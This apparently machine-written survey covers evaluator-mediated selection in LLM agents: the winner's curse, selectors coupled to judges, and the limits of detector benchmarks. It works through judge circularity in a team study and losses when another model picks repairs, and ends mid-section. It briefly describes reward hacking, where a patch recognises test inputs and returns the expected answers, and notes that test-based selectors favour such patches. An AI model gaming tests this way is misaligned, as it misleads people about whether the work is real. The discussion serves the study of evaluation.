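# Benchmarks for evaluator-mediated selection in LLM agents, and the limits set by their authors' choice of cases

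## How an evaluator can shape what an agent picks, and what a test of it can show

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure, and publish the results as leaderboards. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring. It can be a suite of software tests, a written rule, or a second language model, usually called a judge, that grades the agent's output.

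Many agents write several answers and submit one, chosen by a part of the agent called the selector. The most convenient signal for the selector is often a score from the same judge or tests that will later grade the agent. The grade then depends partly on how good the answer is and partly on how well it happens to suit that evaluator. Evaluator-mediated selection is any choice that depends on an evaluator's signal, so that swapping the evaluator could change which answer the agent submits.

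### Eight patches and one submission

A coding agent might receive a bug report and a software repository, then run eight times and write eight patches (proposed changes to the code). A judge scores each patch, the selector submits the highest-scoring one, and an evaluator grades the submission.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested a selector that picks one patch from several attempts by a model. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repository-level programming tasks graded by hidden tests. A single attempt by the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts, at least one patch was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and the selector picked a correct patch on 76.4%. The selector relied on other model calls that accepted or rejected single patches or compared them in pairs. It never saw the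 hidden tests, so the 9.4-point gain over a single attempt did not come from access to them. If the selector had been able to run those tests, the score would have been 79.0%, which would have looked like a slightly better agent on a leaderboard.

The choice of signal matters a good deal even when the same model wrote all the patches. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a verifier scores 16 patches per task between 0 and 1, and the top one goes to the hidden tests. For one of the two models that wrote the patches, the picks solved 33.6% of tasks when the verifier used tests and 40.6% when it used a rubric. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) surveys other selectors, which rank whole patches, filter them with tests or ask an LLM judge. Any of these selectors can be harmless or harmful, depending on where its signal comes from.

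In the eight-patch pipeline, the evaluator's signal can influence the selection in several ways. Most simply, the judge and the evaluator may be the same model with the same grading prompt, or the same test suite run twice. The signal can also reach a separate selector as a number in its prompt, as the judge's written reasons, or as ranking scores sent directly to the planning step. An agent that stores old grades in memory may also use them to choose among new patches. *AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports all four of these indirect routes in code-repair agents. Each route is a coupling channel, but a grade that arrives after the submission and isn't stored does not create one.

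### Bias, noise and reward hacking

Leaderboards shift for other reasons as well, and a test for evaluator-mediated selection has to leave those alone.

A judge that gives long answers higher marks is biased even if no agent uses its scores. Researchers can find that bias without running an agent, by comparing the judge's verdicts on single answers with human verdicts. When a selector picks by the judge's verdicts, the bias affects the result twice, because it makes the selector favor long patches and then raises the grade those patches receive.

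Ordinary noise changes agents' rankings even when their selectors have no information about the evaluator. The same agent will solve a slightly different set of tasks on a second run, and a judge may score the same patch differently on a second reading.

An agent hacks its reward when it produces output that exploits a flaw in the scoring, such as a patch that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. In evaluator-mediated selection, all eight candidates can be honest attempts, and the evaluator's signal only determines which of them goes forward. The two can combine. If one patch in the pool games the tests, a selector that uses test results will tend to choose it. Hu and colleagues separate the two at the selector's input, which seems the right place because an experimenter can intervene there.

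In that intervention, called blinding, the experimenter removes the evaluator's signal from the selector's input, keeps the task, the eight patches and the final evaluator the same, and checks whether the selector still submits the same patch. A changed pick is some evidence of a coupling channel, but a selector with some randomness will sometimes change its pick anyway. Suppose it does so on 20% of tasks when the experimenter reruns it with the same input, and on 50% when the experimenter blinds it. Then only the extra 30 percentage points are evidence of coupling, and some of those may come from the selector handling incomplete input badly.

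A test therefore needs negative controls, which are cases that a good detector does not flag because the winner changes for a reason other than the one it should find. Examples include shuffling the order of candidates or truncating the context.

### The winner's curse in numbers

A small calculation shows how much a grade can gain from this. Suppose the true quality of the eight patches is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's estimate of each patch is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 1.

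The variance of the judge's scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The highest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.42. The winning patch therefore has an expected score of 1.41 × 1.42, or about 2.01.

The winning patch's true quality is, on average, lower than its score. Half the variance in the scores comes from quality and half from error, so the best estimate of quality for a patch with score s is s/2. This also holds for the winner because the selector looked only at scores, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.01. If the judge's score is also used as the grade, the average grade on the leaderboard will be 2.01, while an independent, unbiased evaluator would give an average of 1.01.

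This overestimate is the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) treats the same problem in decision analysis, where analysts rank alternatives by uncertain estimates of their value. Selection did help here, but the grade is double the real gain. A random pick would have an expected quality of 0, and a flawless judge would reach 1.42.

The table repeats the calculation for other pool sizes and for better and worse judges.

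| Patches | Standard deviation of judge's error | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.18 | 0.64 |

The worst judge gives the highest winning score but selects the poorest submission. The gap between the winner's score and its true quality also narrows as the patches differ more in true quality. If all eight patches are equally good, the winner's score still averages 1.42 above its true quality, and all of that is error. Smith and Winkler (2007) found that a simulation error had made some of their paper's original figures wrong, but their correction upheld the narrowing.

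The first figure, 2.01, assumes that the judge's error stays the same each time the patch is scored, as it would if the judge consistently favors that style of code or if the benchmark reuses the old score. If the judge instead makes a new, independent error each time, scoring the winner again gives 1.01 on average, even with the same judge. Most pairs of evaluators have partly correlated errors. If a second evaluator's errors are the same size as the judge's and correlate with them at ρ, it gives the winner 1.01 + 1.01ρ on average, or about 1.51 when ρ is 0.5. Switching to a different model with similar errors therefore removes only part of the problem.

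Averaging over more tasks does not remove the inflation either, because the winner's score on each task is inflated by the same expected amount. It only makes the leaderboard's inflated score more precise.

Similar errors occur in real systems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on the same small set of questions each round. With 16 questions, the final score on that set exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The error here comes from luck with the reused questions rather than from a judge's preferences.

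In a separate check, they compared each round's best-scoring rewrite with that round's average rewrite. When rewrites were scored on 16 questions, the best one's advantage on fresh questions was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. The figure in the worked example above is 50%, so its shrinkage is close to the smallest they observed. Their remedy is to score the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop never uses for selection. This removes the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate can still be off by about 6 points.

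Larger pools also make picking harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that LLM judges were less accurate at picking a research agent's one sound run from among four to seven flawed ones than at scoring a single pair. Part of that drop occurs because each extra flawed run is another chance for one to outscore the sound run by luck.

### Measuring a reshuffled leaderboard, and measuring a detector

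If every agent used the same judge and the same number of patches, the bonus would be similar for all of them and the ranking might still hold. The ranking becomes less reliable when only some agents have the channel.

Suppose agent A selects its submissions by the evaluator's own score and agents B, C and D do not. A's submissions have a true quality of 1.0, but the evaluator gives them 2.0. It gives B, C and D 1.6, 1.3 and 0.5, which match their true quality, so the order is A, B, C, D. An independent evaluator would give A 1.0, and the order would become B, C, A, D.

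Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four agents make six pairs, so if two rankings differ on the order of A and B and of A and C but match on the other four pairs, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

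Rank displacement is how many places an agent moves in the ranking when the evaluator changes. A moves two places, but B and C also move one place each although nothing about them changed, so we cannot tell from displacement alone which agent has the coupling channel.

That requires a detector, and the usual measure for detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. Suppose a detector gives two coupled agents suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two uncoupled agents 0.6 and 0.2. The coupled agent scores higher in three of the four possible coupled-uncoupled pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

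AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four scores would leave it at 0.75, but an alarm set to go off above 0.5 would then never sound. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, which is the share of coupled cases that the alarm catches.

AUROC also depends on which negatives the authors include. A crude detector might output 1 whenever blinding or any other intervention changes the winner, and 0 otherwise. If the winner changes in every coupled case and stays the same in every negative case, its AUROC is 1. If the authors instead use negative controls in which shuffling the candidate order changes the winner, the detector outputs 1 for every case. Every comparison is then a tie, and AUROC drops to 0.5.

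### What a benchmark of known cases measures

Testing a detector requires cases with known answers. Authors usually build these themselves by adding a coupling channel to an agent, or cutting one, and checking whether the detector detects the change. Their design space is the set of cases they could have produced with the categories, tools and systems they chose, and real agents may couple to evaluators in ways outside it. Hu and colleagues worry that success on their own 80 core cases might show only that a detector can find patterns they designed themselves.

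The worry has a simple form. Let u be the share of real coupled cases that lie outside the design space. Then

overall detection = (1 − u) × rate inside + u × rate outside.

The benchmark measures the detection rate on the inside cases. Suppose that rate is 0.95 and u, the share of cases outside, is 0.3. The inside cases then contribute 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 to the overall detection rate. The outside cases contribute between 0, if the detector misses them all, and 0.3, if it catches them all. So the overall rate can lie anywhere from 0.665 to 0.965.

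Adding more inside cases makes the measured 0.95 more precise but doesn't narrow the range for overall detection. With 100 inside cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.4. The range remains 0.3 wide in both cases, because its width is u and the rate outside is still unknown. Testing even ten outside cases would narrow the range. If the detector caught eight of them, a 95% confidence interval for the rate outside would run from about 0.44 to 0.97, and overall detection would lie between roughly 0.80 and 0.96.

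That calculation makes two generous assumptions. It treats the ten cases as a random sample of cases outside the design space, which is very hard to arrange when nobody has a list to sample from. It also treats u as known, but benchmark authors rarely have any estimate of it. Even the figure of 0.95 holds for the benchmark's own mix of cases, which may differ from the real mix inside the design space. The same problem affects false alarms, since negative controls also come from somebody's list of things that might go wrong.

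In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" to discuss when it is reasonable to extend a result beyond the tested cases. A projection carries a conclusion from specified observations to unobserved cases, and projectibility concerns whether evidence justifies that step for a stated target and use. On this account, projectibility can be judged only for a particular result, applied to particular cases under particular conditions, and not for a benchmark in general.

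In Goodman's own example, every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a word he made up for things that are either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Both descriptions fit every emerald on record, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

The same ambiguity arises with detectors. Every case in a benchmark may fit both "it detects evaluator signals that reach the selector" and "it detects judge scores in the selector's prompt". The two descriptions differ for an agent that keeps writing patches until one passes some score and then submits the latest. A detector that fits only the second description would miss this agent, because no score appears in the selector's prompt, even though a different evaluator would have stopped the agent at a different patch. Reynolds points out that adding items from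 the same narrow rule may not separate such descriptions at all.

Other kinds of evidence can separate them. Reynolds lists direct samples from the target cases, deliberate changes to features that might matter, background knowledge about why some differences are dangerous, and replication at a new level, such as another family of systems. Testers should hold back units that match the claim they want to make. To claim that a detector works on new kinds of channel, they must keep whole kinds out of its development, because holding back a random tenth of the cases supports only a claim about more cases of the same kinds. To claim that it works on new agents, they need agents from a different lineage, and repeated runs of one agent do not count as several agents.

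Each claim is then judged "supported", "defeated" or "unresolved". In the example with u = 0.3, the claim about inside cases is supported and the claim about all real cases is unresolved, which is more useful to report than a single score. The framework is more an argument about evidence than a tested method. Reynolds illustrates it with constructed legal-research results and calls for prospective studies of whether such audits improve decisions. He also concedes that evaluators must identify the differences that could defeat a claim, and that they may miss some. This is a serious limit for coupling channels, because people who never thought of a channel can't build a case for it or hold one back.

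## One judge that both chooses and scores answers

A pipeline's description sometimes shows a coupling channel but not how much it inflates the results. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) reports such a case, although its experiment studied a different question, whether a team of different language models does better than several copies of one. Three judge models picked the winning answers, and the same three then graded them. Maryanskyy later had new judges grade the outputs again, so we can see how far the grades fell.

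### Five combinations, 42 tasks

Two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about mixed teams. Both used another model to blend the team's answers into one, and Maryanskyy suspected that picking a single answer would give a different result.

The experiment used 42 tasks, six in each of seven categories: coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarization. Many tasks, such as retelling a myth or drafting a facial recognition policy, have no answer key. Five combinations of team and selection method each ran once on every task, for a total of 210 runs.

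The uniform team was three copies of Claude Opus. The diverse team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For both, a panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2 compared the three candidate answers in pairs and picked one. The diverse team also ran with a majority vote, in which each agent named the best candidate, and with synthesis, in which Claude Sonnet blended all three answers into one. In the fifth combination, the panel picked the answer for a version of the diverse team in which the smaller Claude Haiku replaced GPT-5.4.

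The judges then compared each final output with a baseline, the best single answer from a run that used only Opus. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means parity with the baseline. Maryanskyy used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strengths from pairwise contests, to adjust the results for differences between judges.

### When a diverse team should win

Let M be the expected quality of a random candidate from the diverse team, and O the expected quality of its best candidate. Selector quality, s, is the share of that gap which the selector captures:

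s = (expected quality of the chosen answer − M) / (O − M)

A random pick has s = 0 and a perfect one has s = 1. Rearranging the definition gives the expected quality of the chosen answer as M + s(O − M). Now suppose that all of the uniform team's answers have quality U, so it makes no difference which one the selector takes. The diverse team wins when M + s(O − M) is greater than U, which means when s is above the threshold

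s* = (U − M) / (O − M).

If M is 60, O is 75 and U is 66, the threshold is 6/15, or 0.4. A selector with s = 0.6 would get 69 from the diverse team, above the uniform team's 66, while one with s = 0.2 would get only 63.

The straight-line formula follows from the definition of s, so no data could contradict it, although Maryanskyy calls it a modeling choice. But the assumption about the uniform team can be wrong. In the programming test by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, picking among eight attempts by a single model gained 9.4 points. If the uniform team's best answers in the example averaged 70, the same selector would help both teams, and the threshold would rise to 6/(15 − 4), or about 0.55.

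Whether s stays the same from one use to the next also matters. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the same ratio and called it "recovery". GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, and picking the top scorer captured 21.0% of the possible gain, measured against reference scores. On a separate set of answer pairs, recovery was 21.1% when GPT-5 scored each answer alone and 61.2% when it compared the two directly. Some deliberately easy pairs raised both of these pairwise figures, and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. Even so, changing how the judge is asked could decide which team wins in the example above.

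The pool of answers also matters. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions with known answers. On questions that the answering model rarely got right, the judge ranked correct answers above wrong ones less than half the time. Its reliability rose on questions where correct answers were more common, even when every pool held two correct and six wrong answers. So s depends on both the judge and the pool, and a threshold from one setting may not apply in another. Maryanskyy estimated s* at about 0.57 from an eight-task pilot, but did not measure s directly in the main experiment.

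### The win rates

| Team | Selection | First panel | Two new judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini, Haiku | Judges | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Diverse | Judges | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Uniform | Judges | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Diverse | Vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Diverse | Synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

In the first panel's verdicts, the diverse team with judges beat the uniform team on 38 of 42 tasks, tied with it on the other four, and beat synthesis on all 42. The team with Haiku scored highest and cost the least to run, but Maryanskyy had not planned that comparison and treats it as exploratory.

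These results support only the upper half of the theory, where a good selector makes a diverse team better than a uniform one. Support for the lower half would require a case where a poor selector makes the diverse team worse. The vote came closest, with 0.496 for the diverse team against 0.512 for the uniform one, but that difference is well within the noise. Synthesis did far worse, but a blended answer isn't one of the candidates, so s does not strictly apply to it.

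The vote may also have failed because each agent chose its own answer, which would split the votes three ways and leave the decision to a random draw. Current models do tend to favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight anonymous answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, and all eight models showed the bias. Telling the judges who wrote each answer weakened the bias slightly.

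### What "53 to 67%" measures

Maryanskyy kept agents and judges separate, so no judge graded a candidate it had written, except Sonnet, which graded its own syntheses. More seriously, the panel that picked the winning answer also supplied its win rate. Any quirk that led the judges to choose an answer could therefore also raise its grade, which is the winner's curse from the eight-patch example.

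The decoupled evaluation removes that link by giving the finished outputs to judges that took no part in selection. Maryanskyy used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5 as these judges. GPT-4o-mini judged 99.6% of its 1,260 comparisons to be ties, so the main results use only the other two.

The order of the five combinations barely changed. Only two neighbors, the uniform team and the vote, swapped places, which gives a Spearman's correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings match. A random order would match the original at least this closely about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders).

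The lead of the diverse team with judges over the three combinations that Maryanskyy had planned to compare it with shrank by 53 to 67%. It fell from 0.631 to 0.299 over synthesis (53%), from 0.298 to 0.111 over the uniform team (63%), and from 0.314 to 0.105 over the vote (67%). The paper describes the 53 to 67% range as a drop in win rates, but the diverse team's win rate in the table fell by 25%, from 0.810 to 0.611.

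Under the new judges, more than half of the apparent benefit of a diverse team disappeared, although the diverse team still did better. Maryanskyy fairly calls this "consistent with partial circularity". The 53 to 67% drop doesn't measure the circular effect alone, because several other things changed along with the judges.

### How ties shrink a gap

A judge that often calls ties pulls every win rate toward 0.5. Suppose a new judge called a tie half the time and otherwise agreed with the first panel. It would give the diverse team a win rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.810, or 0.655. The team's lead over the baseline would halve even if the first evaluation had not been circular.

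The real judges called ties about that often. Gemini Flash called a tie in 76.7% of its comparisons and GLM-5 in 50.3%. Excluding the uniform team, on which both always called ties, the rates are about 71% and 38%, which average to roughly 54%. If the first panel seldom called ties, ties alone could account for most of the shrinkage.

The synthesis results allow a rough check. No judge picked those outputs, so circular selection cannot have affected their grades. Their win rate still rose from 0.179 to 0.312 under the new judges, 41% closer to parity. If the diverse team's lead over the baseline had shrunk by the same 41%, its new win rate would have been about 0.68, but the new judges gave it 0.61. Circularity might explain the remaining 0.07, about a third of the total fall. For the team with Haiku, the same calculation leaves less than 0.03. These figures are guesses, because they assume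 that the switch of judges moves every combination's win rate toward parity by the same proportion, which may well be wrong. Still, they suggest that much of the shrinkage has another cause.

All 756 verdicts on the uniform team, 252 from each of the three new judges, were ties. Maryanskyy concludes that three copies of Opus write functionally identical answers, so a selector has nothing to choose between.

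That is hard to reconcile with the first panel, in which DeepSeek gave the uniform team a win rate of 0.619. It could not have done so by calling only ties. A tie also doesn't prove that two answers are equally good. In 3,662 of Landesberg's pairs, the judge had given both answers the same score although their reference scores differed. When asked to compare the two answers directly, it stated a preference in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those preferences were correct.

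GLM-5 also never showed a preference between poems or stories written in separate runs, which is odd because it usually showed one elsewhere. If the baseline came from the same Opus run as the uniform team's answers, some comparisons may have compared a text with itself. Rereading a sample of the 756 pairs would show whether this happened.

The ties matter because Maryanskyy uses the uniform team as a control. The same judges picked and graded its answers and gave it only 0.512, which he takes as evidence that they do not inflate the scores of answers they select. But if the judges saw no difference between the candidates, they had no favorites whose scores they could inflate. A better control would have used equally good candidates that differed in style, so that a biased panel could have preferred some over others.

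### When a new judge is a related judge

Two of the three original judges share a developer with an agent on the diverse team: Claude Sonnet with Claude Opus, and GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4. The third, DeepSeek, shares a developer with none of the agents. Sonnet gave the diverse team a win rate of 0.958 and GPT-5-mini gave it 0.756, but DeepSeek gave it only 0.595, slightly below the 0.619 it gave the uniform team. Maryanskyy says that DeepSeek showed the same pattern more weakly. That is true of the comparisons with voting and synthesis, but not of the comparison between teams, where DeepSeek scored the uniform team higher. With 42 tasks, that difference of 0.024 could easily be chance.

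A judge's preference for models from its own family is hard to measure, because those models may simply write better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared the families' answers in pairs. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers a win rate of 0.620, while the other three judges gave the same answers 0.544 on average. Each family's answers had a higher win rate under its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, even though no judge graded its own text.

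Familiarity may partly explain the preference. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for that predictability removed 61% of the family effect in the statistical model. This correlation does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same kind of bias in GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Llama also had the smallest lift in the study by Awuni and colleagues, so the size of the effect seems to vary considerably between families.

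Sonnet's role in choosing the answers is a more likely explanation for its 0.958 than family preference. The baseline was an Opus answer on every task, so a preference for Opus would have counted against the diverse team. Family preference could have helped the diverse team when GPT-5-mini was the judge, because that team included a model from GPT-5-mini's family and the baseline did not.

The new panel has the same weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash is related to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on the diverse team, while the baseline had no Gemini model. Only GLM-5 was unrelated to every agent. If Gemini Flash has the average lift that Awuni and colleagues found, 6.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote every winning answer, then Flash, as one of two judges, would add about 0.03 to the diverse team's win rate. Removing that would lower the reported rate from 0.611 to about 0.58, and the correction would be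 smaller if Gemini wrote only some of the winners. The advantage probably survives this correction, but new judges are not necessarily independent. Even unrelated judges may favor long or confident answers, and changing the panel would not remove a bias that the old and new judges share.

A judge's preference for its own answers is sometimes justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested judges on problems with known answers. On math problems where only one of two answers was correct, the largest Qwen model was right in about 97% of the cases where it preferred its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Distinguishing justified from unjustified preference requires an answer key, which most of Maryanskyy's tasks lack.

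One of the three comparisons also has evidence from tasks with known answers. Ji and colleagues replayed 81,390 fixed pools of answers and graded the results against an answer key. Majority voting was right 63.82% of the time, and adding a judge's ranking to the vote count raised that to about 71%. This supports the claim that a judge can improve on a vote, and the final grades did not depend on a judge's taste. However, the gain was on exam questions, and the vote counted matching answers instead of asking agents to name a favorite.

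Human graders are the usual substitute for an answer key on open-ended tasks. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a review of flaws in evaluation by language models, recommends them as a guard against circularity and proposes measuring the damage circularity does by how much a leaderboard changes when people do the grading. Maryanskyy has no human grades but names them as a priority, especially for the creative and policy tasks.

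A test that needs less new data would keep the original judges and change only their roles. Two would pick the answer and the third would grade it, with each taking a turn as the grader. Comparing those grades with the ones the same judge gives when it has helped to pick would isolate the effect of selection, because the judge's tendencies to call ties and favor certain model families would be the same in both cases. Maryanskyy has published the raw pairwise verdicts, so much of the test would need no new answers from the agents, only new comparisons with the baseline where two judges pick a different winner than all three did.

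## Repairs chosen by an evaluator other than the agent that runs them

Most of Maryanskyy's tasks had no answer key, so he could check his judges only against other judges. Repairs to failed agent runs can be tested more firmly, because a developer can change one action, let the agent continue from there, and see whether the task now succeeds. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) used this method to measure how much less often an agent succeeds when something else picks its repair.

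The evaluator that picks a repair is often a stronger model, a deterministic rerun, or a judge that reads the log. In every case, the environment grades the task's outcome.

### Net gain and selection loss

At step t of a failed run, the agent had the history h_t in front of it and took the action a_t. A single-step repair r replaces that action with another, a′, and an executor e carries out the rest of the run. The executor is a model together with its prompt, sampling settings and rules for invalid actions. Let p_e(h_t, a) be the probability that the task succeeds when the next action is a and e does the rest. The repair's net gain is

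R_e(r) = p_e(h_t, a′) − p_e(h_t, a_t)

The second term is needed because a failed run may succeed when rerun without any repair. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 536 failed web tasks and found that outcomes changed in both directions. In one case, the rerun gave an acceptable answer although the original fault remained. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the same term and call it a placebo, because the agent restarts from the same point with its original action.

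The deployed agent, e₀, is the one that will have to run the repair. Matched selection uses that agent's own rollouts, which are runs continued from a given point, to estimate every candidate's net gain. It then picks the highest, r★. Another evaluator c picks r_c, and its selection loss is

L_c = average over failed runs of [R_e₀(r★) − R_e₀(r_c)]

Both terms measure how much a repair helps the deployed agent, whichever evaluator picked it. A loss of 0.25 means the agent succeeds 25 percentage points less often than it would with a repair picked from its own rollouts. The loss can be negative because matched selection has a limited number of rollouts and can miss the best repair.

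### A failed run and a trip to the fridge

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The agent can't see inside a closed container until it opens it. In one failed run by Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, Liao and Liang tried six alternative actions at each of three steps, for a total of 18 candidate repairs.

The best repair for the 7B agent was to go to the fridge at step 0. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B ran the rest of the task, the best repair was the same action at step 20. A repair at step 0 could not improve the result, because the 14B model already succeeded from there without help.

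This example of how the loss arises uses invented numbers that fit this pattern. Suppose that from step 0 the 7B agent succeeds in 1 of 15 rollouts with its original action and in 14 of 15 after going to the fridge. The net gain of 13/15, or 0.87, is the highest of the 18, so matched selection picks this repair. In another 15 rollouts of each action, held out for scoring, the agent succeeds 2 and 13 times, so the net gain falls to 11/15, or 0.73.

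The 14B model succeeds in all 10 of its rollouts from step 0 with either action, a net gain of 0. At step 20, the fridge repair raises the model's successes from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10, and the model picks it. In the 7B agent's scoring rollouts, the same repair raises successes only from 2 in 15 to 8 in 15, a gain of 0.40. The selection loss on this run is 0.73 − 0.40 = 0.33.

A third model, Qwen3.8-flash, was the most capable of the three and succeeded from every starting point in the real run. All its net gains were zero, so it could only pick repairs at random, which made it the least useful of the three for identifying what the 7B agent needed.

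### The measured losses

The main experiments used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store that gives each purchase a reward between 0 and 1. The deployed agents were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 60 failed runs for each agent in each environment. In normal use, the deployed agent samples its next word with some randomness. In greedy replay, it always takes the most probable next word, which makes reruns repeatable. The table gives selection losses with 90% intervals, measured in success probability for ALFWorld and in reward for WebShop.

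| Environment and deployed agent | Greedy replay picks | Qwen 14B picks | The other small model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 0.135 [0.090, 0.183] | 0.255 [0.193, 0.316] | 0.074 [0.038, 0.113] |
| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 0.082 [0.048, 0.122] | – | 0.098 [0.059, 0.141] |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 0.061 [0.036, 0.086] | 0.073 [0.046, 0.101] | 0.081 [0.046, 0.114] |
| WebShop, Llama 8B | 0.131 [0.083, 0.181] | – | 0.166 [0.117, 0.217] |

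Matched selection gained 0.82 for the 7B agent in ALFWorld but only 0.15 in WebShop. The WebShop losses were 41 to 55% of the gain from matched selection there, which is large relative to what a repair could achieve.

Losses varied widely for judges that only read the log. On a separate set of ALFWorld failures, a reasoning judge that knew which model would run the repair lost 0.53 [0.41, 0.66]. When Liao and Liang also told it what was in every container, in all 30 runs it picked the action that a planning program proposed, but it still lost 0.19 because it often placed that action at the wrong step. The same judge lost only 0.06 in a fully visible grid puzzle.

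### When the agent's successor does the picking

On the same 60 ALFWorld failures, fine-tuned successors of the 7B agent picked even worse repairs for it than the 14B model did. Liao and Liang trained these successors on successful repairs from other ALFWorld games. Two successors trained on labels that included the planner's proposals scored 0.598 [0.527, 0.668] and 0.586 [0.521, 0.653] below matched selection. Two more, trained without proposals that came only from the planner, scored 0.557 [0.483, 0.634] and 0.548 [0.476, 0.623] below it. Matched selection beat a random pick by 0.71 here, so the successors' picks were only slightly better than random.

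Training had taught the successors to handle many situations where the old agent needed help. The old agent succeeded 12% of the time when continuing from the steps under test, compared with 21 to 46% for the successors. This improvement explains only part of the loss, which stayed around 0.5 even on runs where the successor usually failed without a repair. When the old agent and a successor picked different repairs, the successor did about equally well with either, while the old agent did far better with its own pick.

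In practice, a developer is more likely to reuse old repairs for a new version than the reverse. Doing so reduced the successors' performance by only 0.02 to 0.05, but repairs helped them little anyway. For three of the four successors, matched selection did not beat random selection by enough for a small loss to be meaningful.

A related analysis measured which steps were still worth repairing after training, but an accidental negative control on another benchmark showed how unreliable this measurement can be. Fine-tuning a 4B model left its success rate almost unchanged (0.638 against 0.641), yet the method, using only three rollouts per estimate, classified 52% of the steps previously labelled worth repairing as no longer worth it. In ALFWorld, with five rollouts per estimate, two halves of the same agent's rollouts disagreed on only 4% of such steps, so the changes measured there are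 more believable.

### Why more rollouts of the wrong model barely help

A substitute's scores reflect both sampling noise and a real difference between the two models. More rollouts reduce only the noise. In the fridge example, a single 14B rollout per candidate might favor step 0 by luck, but a thousand per candidate would favor step 20 every time.

In ALFWorld, repairs picked by the 14B model gained the 7B agent 0.38 with one rollout per candidate, 0.57 with five and 0.63 with twenty. Repairs picked using the 7B agent's own rollouts gained it 0.63 with one per candidate, 0.77 with two and 0.82 with five. Twenty 14B rollouts took 31 to 39 times as much GPU time as the single 7B rollout that produced the same gain.

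To check the difference, Liao and Liang ran new rollouts on the 37 failures where the two models had picked different repairs. The 7B agent gained 0.33 [0.23, 0.44] more from its own earlier pick than from the 14B model's, and the 14B model gained 0.18 [0.11, 0.25] more from its own. The combined difference was 0.51, down from 0.65 in the rollouts used to identify these cases, as expected from the winner's curse. For Llama, the apparent opposite preference shrank from 0.14 to 0.02, which is within noise. Llama mostly failed to distinguish the repairs the 7B agent needed from the rest.

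The two Qwen models disagreed mainly about where to intervene. When Liao and Liang later compared repairs within a single step, 86% of the 14B model's choices in ALFWorld matched the 7B agent's, and its choices were worth nearly as much to the agent (0.68 against 0.72). The large loss appears only when the 14B model has to choose between steps. This is partly because the 14B model succeeds at steps where the smaller agent struggles, but the loss was still 0.17 [0.11, 0.24] in the 41 runs where the 14B model succeeded less than half the time at the crucial step without a repair.

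When Liao and Liang scored repairs only by success after the repair, without subtracting the original action's success, the 14B model's loss in ALFWorld was 0.29, slightly higher than with the subtraction. The subtraction therefore doesn't seem to cause the problem, even though it leaves a strong model with no gain to measure.

### How Liao and Liang limited their own influence

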